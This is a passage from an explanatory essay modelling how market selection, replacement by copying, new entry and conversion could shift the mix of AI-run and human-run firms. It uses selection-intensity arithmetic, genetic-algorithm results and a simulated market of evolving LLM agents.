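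The result can change when some owners are more patient than others. In the model's examples, each owner reinvests a fixed share of revenue, and more patient owners reinvest a larger share. Suppose a human-run firm turns each dollar of inputs into $1.10 of revenue and its owner reinvests 95 per cent. Its capital grows by 4.5 per cent a year. An AI-run firm turns each dollar into $1.15, but its less patient owner reinvests only 90 per cent, so its capital grows by 3.5 per cent. If these rates continued, the human-run firm would double in size relative to its more efficient rival about every 72 years.

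Risk can also cause a firm to fail even when it has a lasting advantage in average profit. A firm that reinvests everything and either grows by 60 per cent or shrinks by half each year, with equal chances, gains 5 per cent a year on average. But one good year and one bad year leave it with 80 per cent of its starting capital, and in the long run it will almost certainly dwindle. Dutta and Radner (1999), whose work Blume and Easley summarise, found that owners who maximise expected dividends leave only a limited reserve in the firm, which a run of losses eventually exhausts. The firms most likely to survive do not maximise expected dividends.

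Selection can even remove all the efficient firms at once. Blume and Easley give an example with two products, say bread and butter. From one unit of input, a bread specialist makes 1 unit of bread and 0.1 of butter, and a butter specialist makes 0.05 of bread and 1 of butter. There are also two less specialised firms. One makes 0.9 of bread and 0.15 of butter, and the other makes 0.3 of bread and 0.7 of butter. These two are inefficient. For example, the specialists could split a unit of input to make the same 0.3 of bread as the second of them, and 0.76 of butter instead of 0.7.

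If customers are fairly willing to replace one product with the other, only the specialists survive. If customers want bread and butter in nearly fixed proportions, prices become unstable. When the bread specialist has a lot of capital, it makes too much bread, the price collapses and the firm loses much of its capital. The market then has too much butter, and the butter specialist loses capital too. The other two firms make a more even mix, so they lose less when prices swing. When the demand for fixed proportions is strong enough, they are the only firms left. In a simulation of a similar market, a newcomer with the bread specialist's technology and a third of the industry's capital lost everything to the inefficient firms. But if the two specialists merged, they could balance their output and would drive the others out.

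This result depends on an unusual combination of products and on the absence of investors who could predict the swings. If all investors predicted correctly, inefficient firms would never receive money, so there would be nothing to select. When investors disagree, selection among firms becomes selection among investors, because a badly run firm can continue as long as somebody will fund it.

Whether the mistaken investors lose their money depends on what they can trade. In a complete market, people can trade claims on every possible future event. Blume and Easley report that if everyone in such a market is equally patient and some investors have correct beliefs, only those investors keep their wealth in the long run. The others trade away claims on events that happen for claims on events that don't. Real markets lack many of these claims, and optimists may then push the price of an asset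 so high that well-informed investors sensibly save less. The optimists keep saving and may eventually own nearly everything. They could keep a loss-making firm alive throughout, whether people or AI systems ran it.

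## How selection intensity turns a small edge into elimination

Selection can take a long time even when it favours the better firm. An organisation with an edge of 0.1σ beats a single human-run rival only 52.8 per cent of the time. Whether such an edge eventually eliminates human-run organisations depends on how much it shifts the mix of organisations in each round and on how many rounds there are. In the 1930s, geneticists began to predict how much a herd would improve if farmers bred only from the best animals, and the same arithmetic works for firms.

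### How far the survivors stand out

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 firms, half are run by humans and half by AI. The human-run firms earn an average of $20 million a year and the AI-run firms $21 million. Within each group, yearly profits follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation (σ) of $10 million, so the AI-run firms have an edge of 0.1σ. Each year is one round, in which the most profitable firms survive and the rest close.

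Selection intensity (i) is the amount by which the survivors' average performance exceeds the average of the whole population, measured in spreads. If half the firms survive, it is about 0.8, which means that the survivors earned about $8 million more than the average firm that year. For a normal distribution the formula is

i = φ(z)/p

Here p is the fraction of firms that survive, and z is the cut-off for survival, measured in spreads above the average. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that cut-off. If 10 per cent survive, the cut-off is 1.28 spreads above the average, the curve's height there is 0.1755, and the intensity is 1.755.

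Felsenstein (2019), in *Theoretical Evolutionary Genetics*, applies the formula to mice that weigh 20 grams on average, with a spread of 2 grams. If a breeder keeps only the heaviest tenth as parents, they weigh about 3.5 grams more on average than the whole population. If their offspring inherit 30 per cent of that difference, they will be only about 1.06 grams heavier than the original population. The gain in the next generation is the parents' lead multiplied by its heritable share, a rule geneticists call the breeder's equation.

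In the market, only a firm's type carries over to the next year, not its luck. The difference between the two types accounts for only about 0.25 per cent of the variance in profits. The survivors beat the average by $8 million, but all except about $20,000 of that was due to luck and therefore doesn't carry over into the next year's average profit.

### From one round to many

Raising a group's average profit by δ saves the firms that would otherwise have fallen just short of the cut-off. Their share of the group is roughly δ times the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, or δφ(z)/σ. Dividing this share by p, the fraction that would have survived anyway, gives the proportional increase in the group's chance of survival, iδ/σ. Felsenstein uses the same step to calculate how quickly selection spreads a gene with a small effect.

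If copies of the survivors fill the empty places, each round multiplies the odds of AI-run to human-run firms by about

exp(iδ/σ)

For a small edge, this is almost the same as 1 + iδ/σ, and it is easier to use over many rounds. The result also requires each firm's luck to be drawn anew every year. It would change under other replacement rules or if differences in quality lasted from year to year.

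If half the firms survive, the multiplier is 1.083. Of the 500 firms of each type, about 260 AI-run and 240 human-run firms survive the first round, and copying the survivors brings the totals to 520 and 480. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. But the multiplier applies again every year, and AI-run firms make up about 69 per cent of the market after ten rounds, 92 per cent after thirty and 99 per cent after 58.

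Ronald Fisher described the spread of a gene in the same form. He multiplied the odds by a constant r each generation and used the logarithm of r to measure the strength of selection, as *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains. In the market that logarithm is iδ/σ. The number of rounds it takes to go from equal numbers to 99 to 1 is the logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by iδ/σ.

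| Survival fraction | Selection intensity | Odds multiplier per round | Rounds from equal numbers to 99 to 1 | Rounds until no human-run firm is left, without luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.195 | 1.020 | 236 | 7 |
| 50% | 0.798 | 1.083 | 58 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 1.192 | 26 | 1 |
| 1% | 2.665 | 1.305 | 17 | 1 |

These numbers are approximate. An exact calculation gives slightly fewer rounds, for example about 224 instead of 236 when 90 per cent survive.

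At 99 to 1, ten of the 1,000 firms are still human-run. If half of all firms survive each round, it takes about 87 rounds in all before only one human-run firm is left, and when that one closes depends on chance. If only one firm in a hundred is AI-run at first, it takes 58 rounds to reach equal numbers and another 58 to reach 99 to 1.

The survival fraction in these calculations covers only closures that depend on performance. Felsenstein shows that the mix of a population depends on the ratio between the two types' rates of survival and reproduction, not on how high those rates are. If a fifth of all firms also close each year because their owners retire or fall ill, and this happens equally often to both types, these closures don't affect the odds. An industry can therefore lose many firms every year without strong selection. These calculations don't show how much of the turnover in real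 markets depends on performance.

### Why a harsher cut adds so little

A rule that keeps 1 per cent of firms is fifty times as selective as one that keeps half, but its intensity is only about 3.3 times as high, because the bell curve falls away so quickly. When 1 per cent survive, a firm needs to be 2.33 spreads above the average, and the survivors average only 2.67 because hardly any firms do much better than the cut-off. If the rule keeps only one firm in a thousand, the intensity rises to 3.37, and the shift to 99 to 1 still takes about 14 rounds. Felsenstein points out that there are practically no individuals more than four spreads above the average to choose from.

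A harsher cut also closes more firms in each round. In the market of 1,000 firms, it takes about 24,000 closures to reach 99 to 1 if 90 per cent survive each round, 29,000 if half survive, 24,000 if a tenth survive and 17,000 if 1 per cent survive. The harshest rule in the table is therefore not much more effective per closure than the mildest, and is faster mostly because it closes more firms at a time.

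With other distributions of luck, a harsher cut may not speed up elimination. The Laplace distribution has a fatter upper tail than the normal, and that tail shrinks by the same proportion with each equal step outward. A given edge therefore raises the chance of survival by the same proportion wherever the cut-off lies in that tail. With the same edge and spread, the shift to 99 to 1 takes about 33 rounds whether the rule keeps half the firms, a tenth or a hundredth.

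### Taking out the luck

Now suppose luck plays no part, and every human-run firm earns exactly $20 million and every AI-run firm exactly $21 million. If 90 per cent of firms survive each round, 100 close in the first, all of them human-run. Copies of the survivors fill the empty places, leaving about 444 human-run firms, down from 500. That number falls to about 383, 314, 238, 153 and 59 over the next five rounds, and the last human-run firms close in the seventh. If only half survive, all 500 human-run firms close in the first round.

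As in the example of five firms, the size of the edge doesn't matter, and one cent would be enough. If the model included luck, a one-cent edge would take billions of rounds to have the same effect.

Removing luck therefore speeds up the shift more than imposing a harsher cut does. With luck, cutting the share of firms that survive each round from 90 per cent to 1 per cent shortens the shift from 236 rounds to 17. Removing luck while keeping the 90 per cent rule shortens it to seven. A model in which every organisation of one type performs exactly alike can predict rapid elimination even if its survival rule looks lenient.

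Models without noise are common in the study of genetic algorithms, which are programs that search for good solutions by repeatedly copying and varying the better candidates in a population. The lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* give a formula for the time it takes copies of the single best candidate to fill the population under a rank rule. If μ of λ candidates survive each round, it is

ln λ / ln(λ/μ)

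If half of 1,000 candidates survive each round, the best one takes over in ten rounds because its copies double each round. The number of rounds doesn't depend on the size of its edge or the spread among candidates. If the best candidate instead had an edge of 0.1σ and new luck each round, its type would need about 173 rounds to grow from 1 of the 1,000 candidates to 999.

Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, studied tournaments in which a few candidates compete at a time and the best score wins, but the scores are unreliable. They modeled how strongly such tournaments select, and extended the model to predict how much noise weakens selection and delays its result. They tested the predictions on a simple problem in which a candidate's true quality is the number of ones in a string of ones and zeros. The model accurately predicted how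 long the algorithm took at a wide range of noise levels.

When the edge is small under a rank rule, the number of rounds to elimination is proportional to the spread, so a modeller who assumes a tenth of the true spread will predict elimination in a tenth of the true time. An error in the survival fraction usually matters less. If a modeller assumes that 10 per cent survive when the true figure is 50 per cent, the predicted time is too short by a factor of only 2.2.

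### When there are only a few organisations

The formula applies to large populations, where good and bad luck average out within each type of firm. In a small market, luck can decide which type survives. Suppose there are ten firms, five of each type, and half survive each round. With an edge of 0.1σ, the AI-run firms take over the market only about two times in three. Otherwise the human-run firms take over, despite their lower average profit, because a few unlucky rounds can eliminate every AI-run firm. With a hundred firms, the AI-run type takes over more than 99 per cent of the time.

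*Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) examines this element of chance, which biologists call genetic drift, under proportional, ranking and tournament selection. Drift gives breeders a reason not to select too strictly. Felsenstein reports a 1960 result by the geneticist Alan Robertson for a breeder who can test only a fixed number of animals per generation. Keeping very few as parents gives the fastest improvement at first, but some useful genes are then lost by chance. For the most improvement in the long run, the breeder should keep the better half.

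The same could happen to organisations if a harsh rule left only two or three survivors. Whatever those survivors had in common would spread through the population, whether or not it had helped them survive.

### The other survival rules

Under the proportional rule, market shares grow in line with profits, so the ratio of the AI-run firms' share to the human-run firms' share is multiplied by 1.05 (21/20) each round. The AI-run firms' combined market share goes from half to 99 per cent in about 94 rounds.

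More generally, the odds grow by a factor of exp(βδ) each round, where β measures how strongly growth responds to performance. In biology, β is the selection gradient, which lecture notes from ICTS (2024), an Indian research institute, define as the increase in log fitness per unit of the trait. Under a rank rule, i/σ takes the place of β. When half the firms survive, i/σ is 0.080 per million dollars of profit, compared with a β of 0.049 in the proportional example.

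Luck weakens selection under the rank rule however many firms there are, but in a large market it cancels out of the proportional rule because the lucky and unlucky firms of each type balance. In such a market, luck also cancels out if growth is exponential in performance, because it raises the average growth of both types by the same factor. Rattray and Shapiro, in *Noisy Fitness Evaluation in Genetic Algorithms and the Dynamics of Learning*, found that normally distributed noise has no effect on exponential selection in an infinite population, although it matters a great deal in a finite one.

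The threshold rule is much slower in this market. A zero-profit threshold lies two standard deviations below the average profit of the human-run firms, so about 97.7 per cent of human-run firms and 98.2 per cent of AI-run firms reach it each year. Even if copies of the survivors again fill the empty places, the odds that a firm is AI-run grow by only half a per cent a round, and reaching 99 to 1 takes about 920 rounds. Most firms are so far above the threshold that an extra million makes no difference to whether they survive.

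Now suppose that firms become more alike, perhaps because they all buy the same software, and the spread falls from $10 million to $5 million. The edge is still $1 million. Under the rank rule with half surviving, the shift now takes 29 rounds instead of 58. Under the proportional rule it still takes 94. Under the threshold rule it takes about 250,000, because zero profit is now four spreads below the human-run average and almost no firm of either type falls that low. Of the three, only the rank rule gets stronger when rivals become more alike. (The exception is a threshold above the average, which most firms miss. It would also get stronger.)

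But if a price war takes $20 million off every firm's profit, the human-run firms break even on average, and half of them miss the threshold each year. With the original spread, the shift to a 99-to-1 ratio then takes about 60 rounds, close to the figure for a rank rule that keeps half the firms.

Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, give a starker comparison for populations without noise. They consider candidates with evenly spaced scores, so that the best is only slightly better than the next best. With 1,000 candidates, their formula for the proportional rule implies that the best one needs about 6,900 rounds to take over. It needs about 13 under a graded version of the rank rule, in which the best candidate leaves two copies, the worst none and the others a number in between according to their rank. They conclude that ranking keeps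 the pressure steady, whereas under the proportional rule it depends on how the scores are distributed.

That steadiness is useful to a programmer who wants the search to finish. Breeders value the rank rule, which they call truncation selection, because no other way of choosing the same number of parents gives those parents a higher average. James Crow and Motoo Kimura examined its efficiency in 1979. According to *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics*, modellers often use truncation because it is simple and efficient to implement, although the proportional rule is the default in many modelling frameworks. Truncation's convenience and efficiency are not evidence that markets select by rank. In the example, the choice between a rank rule and a zero-profit threshold changes the time to reach a ratio of 99 to 1 by a factor of 16. *The Effects of Selection on Noisy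 Fitness Optimization* found that the choice of rule can also determine which type wins if the two types have different spreads.

### Edges that shrink or grow

So far the edge has been constant. It could shrink as AI-run firms become common, for instance if part of their profit comes from human-run firms' mistakes. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* models this for two kinds of trader under the proportional rule. Disciplined traders profit from the mispricing that impulsive traders cause. Impulsive traders also benefit, because disciplined traders keep prices closer to true values and make it easier to buy and sell. Each type therefore does best when it is rare. In the paper's numerical example, disciplined traders settle at 37.5 per cent of the market from any starting mix.

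Algorithmic and AI trading make disciplined trading cheaper, which raises the share of disciplined traders. In the example, where each type's basic return is 1, disciplined trading initially costs 0.4 more than impulsive trading. Impulsive traders would disappear only if it came to cost 0.6 less. If the two types harm each other instead, 37.5 per cent becomes a tipping point: disciplined traders take over the market if their initial share is above it and vanish if it is below.

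Human-run firms can survive in this way only if the edge falls to zero while some of them are still left. Under the rank rule, shrinking the edge from $1 million to $100,000 makes elimination ten times slower but doesn't prevent it.

The edge could also grow as AI systems improve. The next table shows how many rounds the market of 1,000 firms takes to go from equal numbers, or equal market shares under the proportional rule, to 99 to 1, again with a spread of $10 million.

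| Edge | Rank rule, 90% survive | Rank rule, half survive | Proportional rule | Threshold at zero profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (0.1σ) | 236 | 58 | 94 | 920 |
| $10 million (1σ) | 17 | 5 | 12 | 212 |
| $20 million (2σ) | 9 | 3 | 7 | 200 |
| $30 million (3σ) | 7 | 2 | 6 | 200 |
| $1 million at first, growing by 10% a round | 30 | 20 | 26 | 210 |

Once the edge exceeds the spread, the type of selection (by rank or by growth) and the harshness of the cut matter much less. With an edge of 0.1σ, the choice among the first three rules can change the time taken by well over a hundred rounds. With an edge of 3σ, all three bring human-run firms down to 1 per cent within seven rounds. The two groups then hardly overlap, so luck seldom saves a human-run firm. When 90 per cent survive, the shift takes as long as it did without luck, because the only remaining limit is how many firms close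 each year.

In the last row, the edge starts at $1 million and grows by 10 per cent a round, so it passes the spread after about 25 rounds. Under the mild rank rule, this growth cuts the time to elimination from 236 rounds to 30. Most of the shift happens near the end, and about a third of the firms are still human-run after 15 rounds. Anyone who estimated the speed of elimination from those first 15 rounds would expect it to take far longer than it does.

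The threshold rule is the exception, because human-run firms continue to close at 2.3 per cent a year however large the edge becomes. The shift therefore still takes about 200 rounds, and it would stop if new human-run firms replaced the ones that closed.

This changes if AI-run firms use their edge to lower prices. With an edge of $30 million, they could cut every firm's average profit by $40 million and still earn $10 million. Human-run firms would then lose $20 million a year on average. Only about 2 per cent of human-run firms would survive each round, compared with 84 per cent of AI-run firms, and the market would pass 99 to 1 in favour of AI-run firms in the second round.

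## How failed organisations are replaced: copying, entry and conversion

In the market of 1,000 firms, copies of the survivors replaced every firm that closed. With the same edge of 0.1σ and the same number of closures each year, a different replacement rule can leave human-run firms with nearly half the market permanently, and another can give them the whole market.

### What survivors pass on

Closing the weakest firms raises the average of those that remain, but the gain lasts only if the survivors keep whatever helped them survive. In a simple example, every firm tosses a coin each January to decide whether people or AI systems will run it that year. If half the firms survive, about 52 per cent of the survivors will have been AI-run, but the share returns to 50 per cent each January when they all toss again. If instead only one firm in ten tosses again each year, the others stay as they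 are and copies of the survivors replace the closed firms, the AI-run share rises over time, but only to about 66 per cent.

Alchian's theory does not explain why a labour-heavy firm would stay labour-heavy. Sidney Winter took up this problem in his Yale dissertation, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He later wrote that natural selection could not occur without a "causal link" between the characteristics of one generation and the next (quoted by Tokumaru in *Innovation and Organization*).

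Winter's solution was to separate what a firm does from the rule it follows. If a firm always sets its price 20 per cent above its costs, the price changes whenever its costs do. The price affects how well the firm does in the market, but the rule persists through these changes.

This distinction also weakened Friedman's claim that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximised profit. Say a human-run firm sets its price 20 per cent above cost out of habit, while an AI-run rival works out the most profitable price every week. If that price happens to be 20 per cent above cost, the two firms charge and earn the same, so competition doesn't favour either. The habit becomes a handicap only when conditions change, and as Tokumaru explains, the new conditions must last long enough to drive the firm out. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*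 (2016), Winter recalls testing Friedman's argument with simple models of an industry and finding that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the idea that firms follow persistent rules, which they called routines and compared to genes. Different routines govern daily operations, investment, and how the firm changes its other routines. Even decisions that look strategic, such as how much to spend on research, mostly follow rules of thumb. Delegation also fits this description. Once a company has set up its systems, contracts and job descriptions so that software decides whom to hire, it will probably hire that way next year too.

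Routines are only loosely comparable to genes. Firms in Nelson and Winter's models don't have offspring, so a successful routine spreads mainly because the firm that uses it grows. Firms also look for better routines on purpose, whereas genes mutate at random.

Alchian proposed imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. When people can't work out what is best, they copy whatever the visibly successful firms have in common. He thought this explained conventional mark-ups, "proper" advertising policies and other habits that look irrational. Copying also spares managers from making their own decision, which might turn out to be an inexcusable mistake. Because people copy imperfectly, they sometimes hit on something better by accident, which others then copy.

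Imitation passes on the causes of success only if imitators can identify them. In the 1,000-firm market, with equal numbers of AI-run and human-run firms, most of the ten most profitable firms would be AI-run in about 55 per cent of years and human-run in about 23 per cent, with ties in the rest. The AI-run firms' edge is so small that a manager who copied the leaders after a single year would quite often copy the wrong type.

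### When founders choose for themselves

New firms don't have to resemble the survivors. Alchian noted that how common a type of organisation becomes depends on both its chance of survival and how often people try it. Winter went further and concluded that a less viable type can dominate an industry if enough firms of that type enter.

To see how much entry matters, suppose founders fill the empty places in the 1,000-firm market, and half of them always choose to run their firms themselves. If 90 per cent of firms survive each year, 100 close and 100 enter, of which 50 are AI-run and 50 are human-run. The mix stops changing when 50 firms of each type also close each year.

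Near the resting point, an AI-run firm has about a 9.2 per cent chance of closing each year, compared with 11.0 per cent for a human-run firm. For each type to lose 50 firms a year, there must be about 544 AI-run firms (50/0.092) and 456 human-run ones. The AI-run share therefore settles near 54 per cent.

If half the firms survive each year, 250 of each type enter. An AI-run firm then has a 48.1 per cent risk of closing, and a human-run firm has a 52.1 per cent risk. Closures match entries at about 520 AI-run and 480 human-run firms, so the AI-run share is only 52 per cent, although five times as many firms close.

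For a small edge, the general formula is

odds in the market = odds among entrants × exp(jδ/σ)

Here j is how far the closing firms fall below the average of all firms, in standard deviations (σ). Selection intensity is the corresponding measure of how far the survivors are above that average. If the worst tenth of firms close, j is 1.755, and an AI-run firm with an edge of 0.1σ is about a sixth less likely to close than a human-run one. If nine tenths close, the closing firms are hardly different from the average firm, so an edge does little to prevent a firm from closing.

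| Survival fraction | Shortfall of closing firms, in spreads (j) | AI-run share if half the entrants are human-run | AI-run share if nine in ten entrants are human-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.665 | 56.6% | 12.7% |
| 90% | 1.755 | 54.4% | 11.7% |
| 50% | 0.798 | 52.0% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 0.195 | 50.5% | 10.2% |

A harsher cull thus brings the mix of firms closer to that of the entrants, whereas it has the opposite effect when survivors fill the places with copies. The market also settles sooner under a harsher cull. It moves halfway to its resting point in one round if half the firms survive, and in six or seven if 90 per cent do.

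A larger edge raises the AI-run share further. With an edge of 1σ, it settles at about 83 per cent when 90 per cent of firms survive and 67 per cent when half survive. But no edge can push the human-run share below that of the human-run firms that have just entered, which is 5 per cent of the market at the higher survival rate and 25 per cent at the lower one. With a very large edge, human-run firms would still be a permanent part of the market, but hardly any of them would last more than a year.

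All this depends on some founders ignoring what has worked for others. If all founders copied survivors, the AI-run share would climb towards 100 per cent as before. When the edge is small, a few independent founders can prevent that. With 90 per cent of firms surviving each year, if nine entrants in ten copy a survivor and the tenth is equally likely to choose either type, the AI-run share settles near 80 per cent. About five founders a year who choose to run their own firms therefore keep about 200 of the 1,000 firms human-run.

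Such founders might stop coming if banks refused to lend to them, or if nobody any longer learned how to run a company without AI. An established type can also have advantages, and human-run organisations start as nearly all organisations. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes simulations by Carroll and Harrison in which weaker strategies often held out against stronger ones if they had gained a sufficient foothold early.

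### When whole firms are copied

So far each firm's luck has been new every year, and only its type has carried over. In the next version, each firm has a fixed quality, which includes its type, location, products and sales manager, and a new firm copies all of it from a survivor. The spread among firms is the same as before, but none of it comes from yearly luck.

The best firm then ranks first in every round, so it never closes. Its copies multiply until they fill the market, which takes about ten rounds if half the firms survive each one and 66 if 90 per cent do. The outcome depends entirely on which type the best firm was at the start.

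Among 1,000 firms, the best usually lies a little more than three spreads above the average. A normal distribution puts about 0.097 per cent of human-run firms more than 3.1 spreads above the human-run average, which is 0.48 of a firm out of 500. For AI-run firms the same bar is only 3.0 spreads above their own average, and 0.135 per cent of them clear it, or 0.67 of a firm. The chance that the best firm is AI-run is therefore about

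0.67/(0.67 + 0.48) = 58 per cent

In the other 42 per cent of cases every AI-run firm disappears, even though AI-run firms were better on average. Increasing the market to a million firms raises the chance that the best firm is AI-run to only about 62 per cent. A larger average advantage has much more effect, and at 1σ the best of 1,000 firms is AI-run about 97 per cent of the time.

When luck was redrawn every year, the same small advantage affected many rounds, and AI-run firms almost always won in a large market. Here the advantage counts only once, in the initial draw. After that, the rules reward whatever made the best firm exceptional, and the firm's type is carried along with its other traits.

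In biology, hitchhiking is the spread of a useless or harmful trait alongside a useful one, and *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* applies the idea to firms. Winter argued similarly in 1991, in a passage Tokumaru quotes, that a very good solution to one problem can make up for several blunders elsewhere, and that whoever copies the successful firm may copy the blunders too. For example, other firms might copy the AI systems of a dominant AI-run firm when its real advantage was a patent.

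A rival can copy only part of a firm. It can buy the same software but not the same location, and staff who were excellent in one company may be mediocre in another. A firm's quality also changes over time, but not completely each year. The two calculations are therefore extreme cases, and the long-run result in a real market depends partly on how much of a firm's success comes from lasting traits that others can copy.

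### Conversion

Existing firms can also convert by imitating successful ones, which requires no closures. If 5 per cent of human-run firms convert each year and no firms close or enter, the number of human-run firms falls from 500 to ten in about 76 years. Under selection with an edge of 0.1σ, where 90 per cent of firms survive each year and copies of survivors replace the rest, the same decline would take 236 years.

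Conversion can also outweigh selection. In the market where 90 per cent of firms survive and half the entrants are human-run, the AI-run share settled near 54 per cent. If 5 per cent of the surviving human-run firms also convert each year, it settles near 68 per cent. Almost all of that change comes from conversion, because the share would reach 66 per cent even if AI-run firms had no edge. An observer who saw human-run firms closing every year while the AI-run share rose might wrongly attribute the whole rise to the closures.

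AI-run firms can also return to human control. If 5 per cent of human-run firms delegate their decisions to AI each year and 2 per cent of AI-run firms do the reverse, with no closures, the AI-run share levels off at 71 per cent (5/7). How far conversion goes depends on why managers convert and whether they can reverse it.

The advantage of converting shrinks as more firms convert. If AI-run firms have an edge of $1 million over human-run ones, each is $900,000 above the market average when one firm in ten is AI-run, but only $100,000 above it when nine in ten are. If 90 per cent of firms survive each year, an AI-run firm's annual risk of closing rises from 8.5 to 9.8 per cent between those two points. Once every firm has converted, the risk is 10 per cent, the same as when people ran them all.

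As other firms convert, the remaining human-run firms go from $100,000 below the average to $900,000 below it, and their risk of closing rises from 10.2 to 11.7 per cent. This increase is noticeable but modest, and it happens only because survival depends on rank. Under a zero-profit threshold, their risk would stay the same unless the conversions also lowered their profits. Conversions harm human-run firms much more when the converts have a large edge or cut their prices.

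Organisations that convert late may not gain the full advantage. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes research by Pontikes and Barnett, who found that organisations which moved into a field of knowledge only after others had shown its value could make less use of it in their markets, because they lacked the long commitment that made it useful. The advantage might also shrink for everyone, since firms with a profitable method change the prices they face when they expand, as Winter argued in 1964. If AI-run firms all need computing power, for instance, their growth could make it more expensive.

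### Selection among AI agents

These calculations make assumptions about how firms differ and what they inherit. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment where they could observe both. They set up markets of 20 AI agents, all using the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In every round, each agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new numbers each time.

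Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. The program then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and asked the model to rewrite that agent's instructions "with variation". A new agent entered the market with the rewritten instructions and 1,000 units.

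Survival thus depended on a threshold, while rank determined which agents could be copied. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and had no information about either rule or how the market paid them. The model that rewrote the instructions also lacked this information. No agent could respond to an incentive or convert, so the process was close to the pure selection that Alchian imagined.

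The researchers also ran a neutral condition without payments. Two randomly chosen agents left each round, and rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents took their places. Each of the three conditions had ten runs of 25 rounds each.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
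| Average removals per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The two markets began about equally harsh, with the average agent losing a little over 200 units a round. In the accuracy market, an agent broke even when 80 per cent of its answers were correct. By the end the average agent was well above that and earned about 70 units a round. In the token market, an agent had to use no more than 100 tokens to avoid a loss, and the average agent still used 160 at the end. It was losing 60 units a round, enough to bankrupt a newcomer in 17 rounds, so removals stayed frequent.

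Some of the instructions that survived selection in the accuracy market told the agent to double-check its calculations and work step by step. In the token market, one surviving instruction called the agent "a silent calculator" and another told it "Do not write a single word".

The neutral condition is needed because rewriting might change the instructions in a particular direction even without selection. In that condition, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points and token use by 73. With only ten runs neither change was statistically significant, but both suggest that the model tends to make instructions more elaborate when rewriting them. Part of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market could have come from rewriting alone. Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition (94 against 67 per cent), although the neutral condition had more than twice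 as many rewritings. Token use was not significantly higher. In the token market, selection acted against the apparent drift, and both accuracy and token use ended significantly lower than in the neutral condition.

Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the better half of a group of AI agents survived each of ten generations, and newcomers devised their strategies after getting advice from the survivors. With the same survival fraction, cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o. The experiment had no neutral condition for comparison, so Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the changes came from how newcomers formed their strategies rather than from selection.

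Copying can greatly reduce the number of lineages in a population. In the neutral condition, chance alone eliminated about 13 of the 20 founding lineages. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the agents in the final round descended from a single founder. Any quirk in that founder's instructions could spread along with the brevity that kept its descendants in business, although each rewriting could also remove the quirk.

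The fall in accuracy was the most striking result, because nothing in the token market rewarded wrong answers. The model works out difficult sums by writing down the steps, so agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average token use and accuracy was 0.82, and it was about as strong within each condition. Biologists call these correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other. When selection acts on only one of them, the breeder's equation predicts that the other will change by the selection gradient multiplied by the covariance between the inherited parts of the two.

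Something similar could happen to firms. Firms in which people approve every contract might be slower but break the law less often. If so, and if customers rewarded only fast delivery, selection for speed would also increase lawbreaking. Delegation to AI could likewise spread as a by-product of selection for low costs, even if nobody preferred AI-run firms. Checking can prevent such side effects. Customers who check the answers won't pay for wrong ones, and Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor performers to do worse where somebody verifies the work.

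The experiment can't show whether AI-run firms would eliminate human-run ones. Every agent was an AI, so the two types couldn't be compared. The agents also never traded, set prices or competed for the same customers, so one agent's earnings didn't reduce another's, and bankruptcy depended only on an agent's own record.

Inheritance was also unusually easy. A new agent needed only a page of text, and it ran on the same model as its parent. A new company that copied another's written procedures would still have to find staff, customers and premises. All the newcomers descended from agents already in the market, so the experiment leaves out independent founders, who could keep a less profitable type in the market. The agents also could not see their own accounts, whereas the managers of a loss-making firm can find out why it is losing money and change how it works before it fails.

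## When survival by rank rewards risk and harm to rivals

So far, AI-run and human-run firms have differed in average performance but not in spread. If their spreads also differ, a harsh rank rule can favour the type with the lower average. Ranking also gives firms a reason to harm one another and to take risks that lower their expected profit.

### A wider spread can beat a higher average

In the market of 1,000 firms, suppose the AI-run half still earns $21 million on average, with a spread of $10 million. The human-run half still earns $20 million on average, but its spread is now $12 million, perhaps because people act on more hunches, some brilliant and some terrible.

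If the cut-off for survival is $26 million, an AI-run firm has to earn $5 million more than the average for its type, and a human-run firm $6 million more. Each amount is half the spread for that type, so firms of both types have a 31 per cent chance of surviving. If fewer firms survive, the cut-off is higher, and human-run firms are more likely to survive than AI-run firms even though they earn less on average.

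| Survival fraction | AI-run survival | Human-run survival | AI-run survival, spreads swapped | Human-run survival, spreads swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.8% | 87.2% | 88.8% | 91.2% |
| 50% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| 31% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 34.1% | 27.7% |
| 10% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
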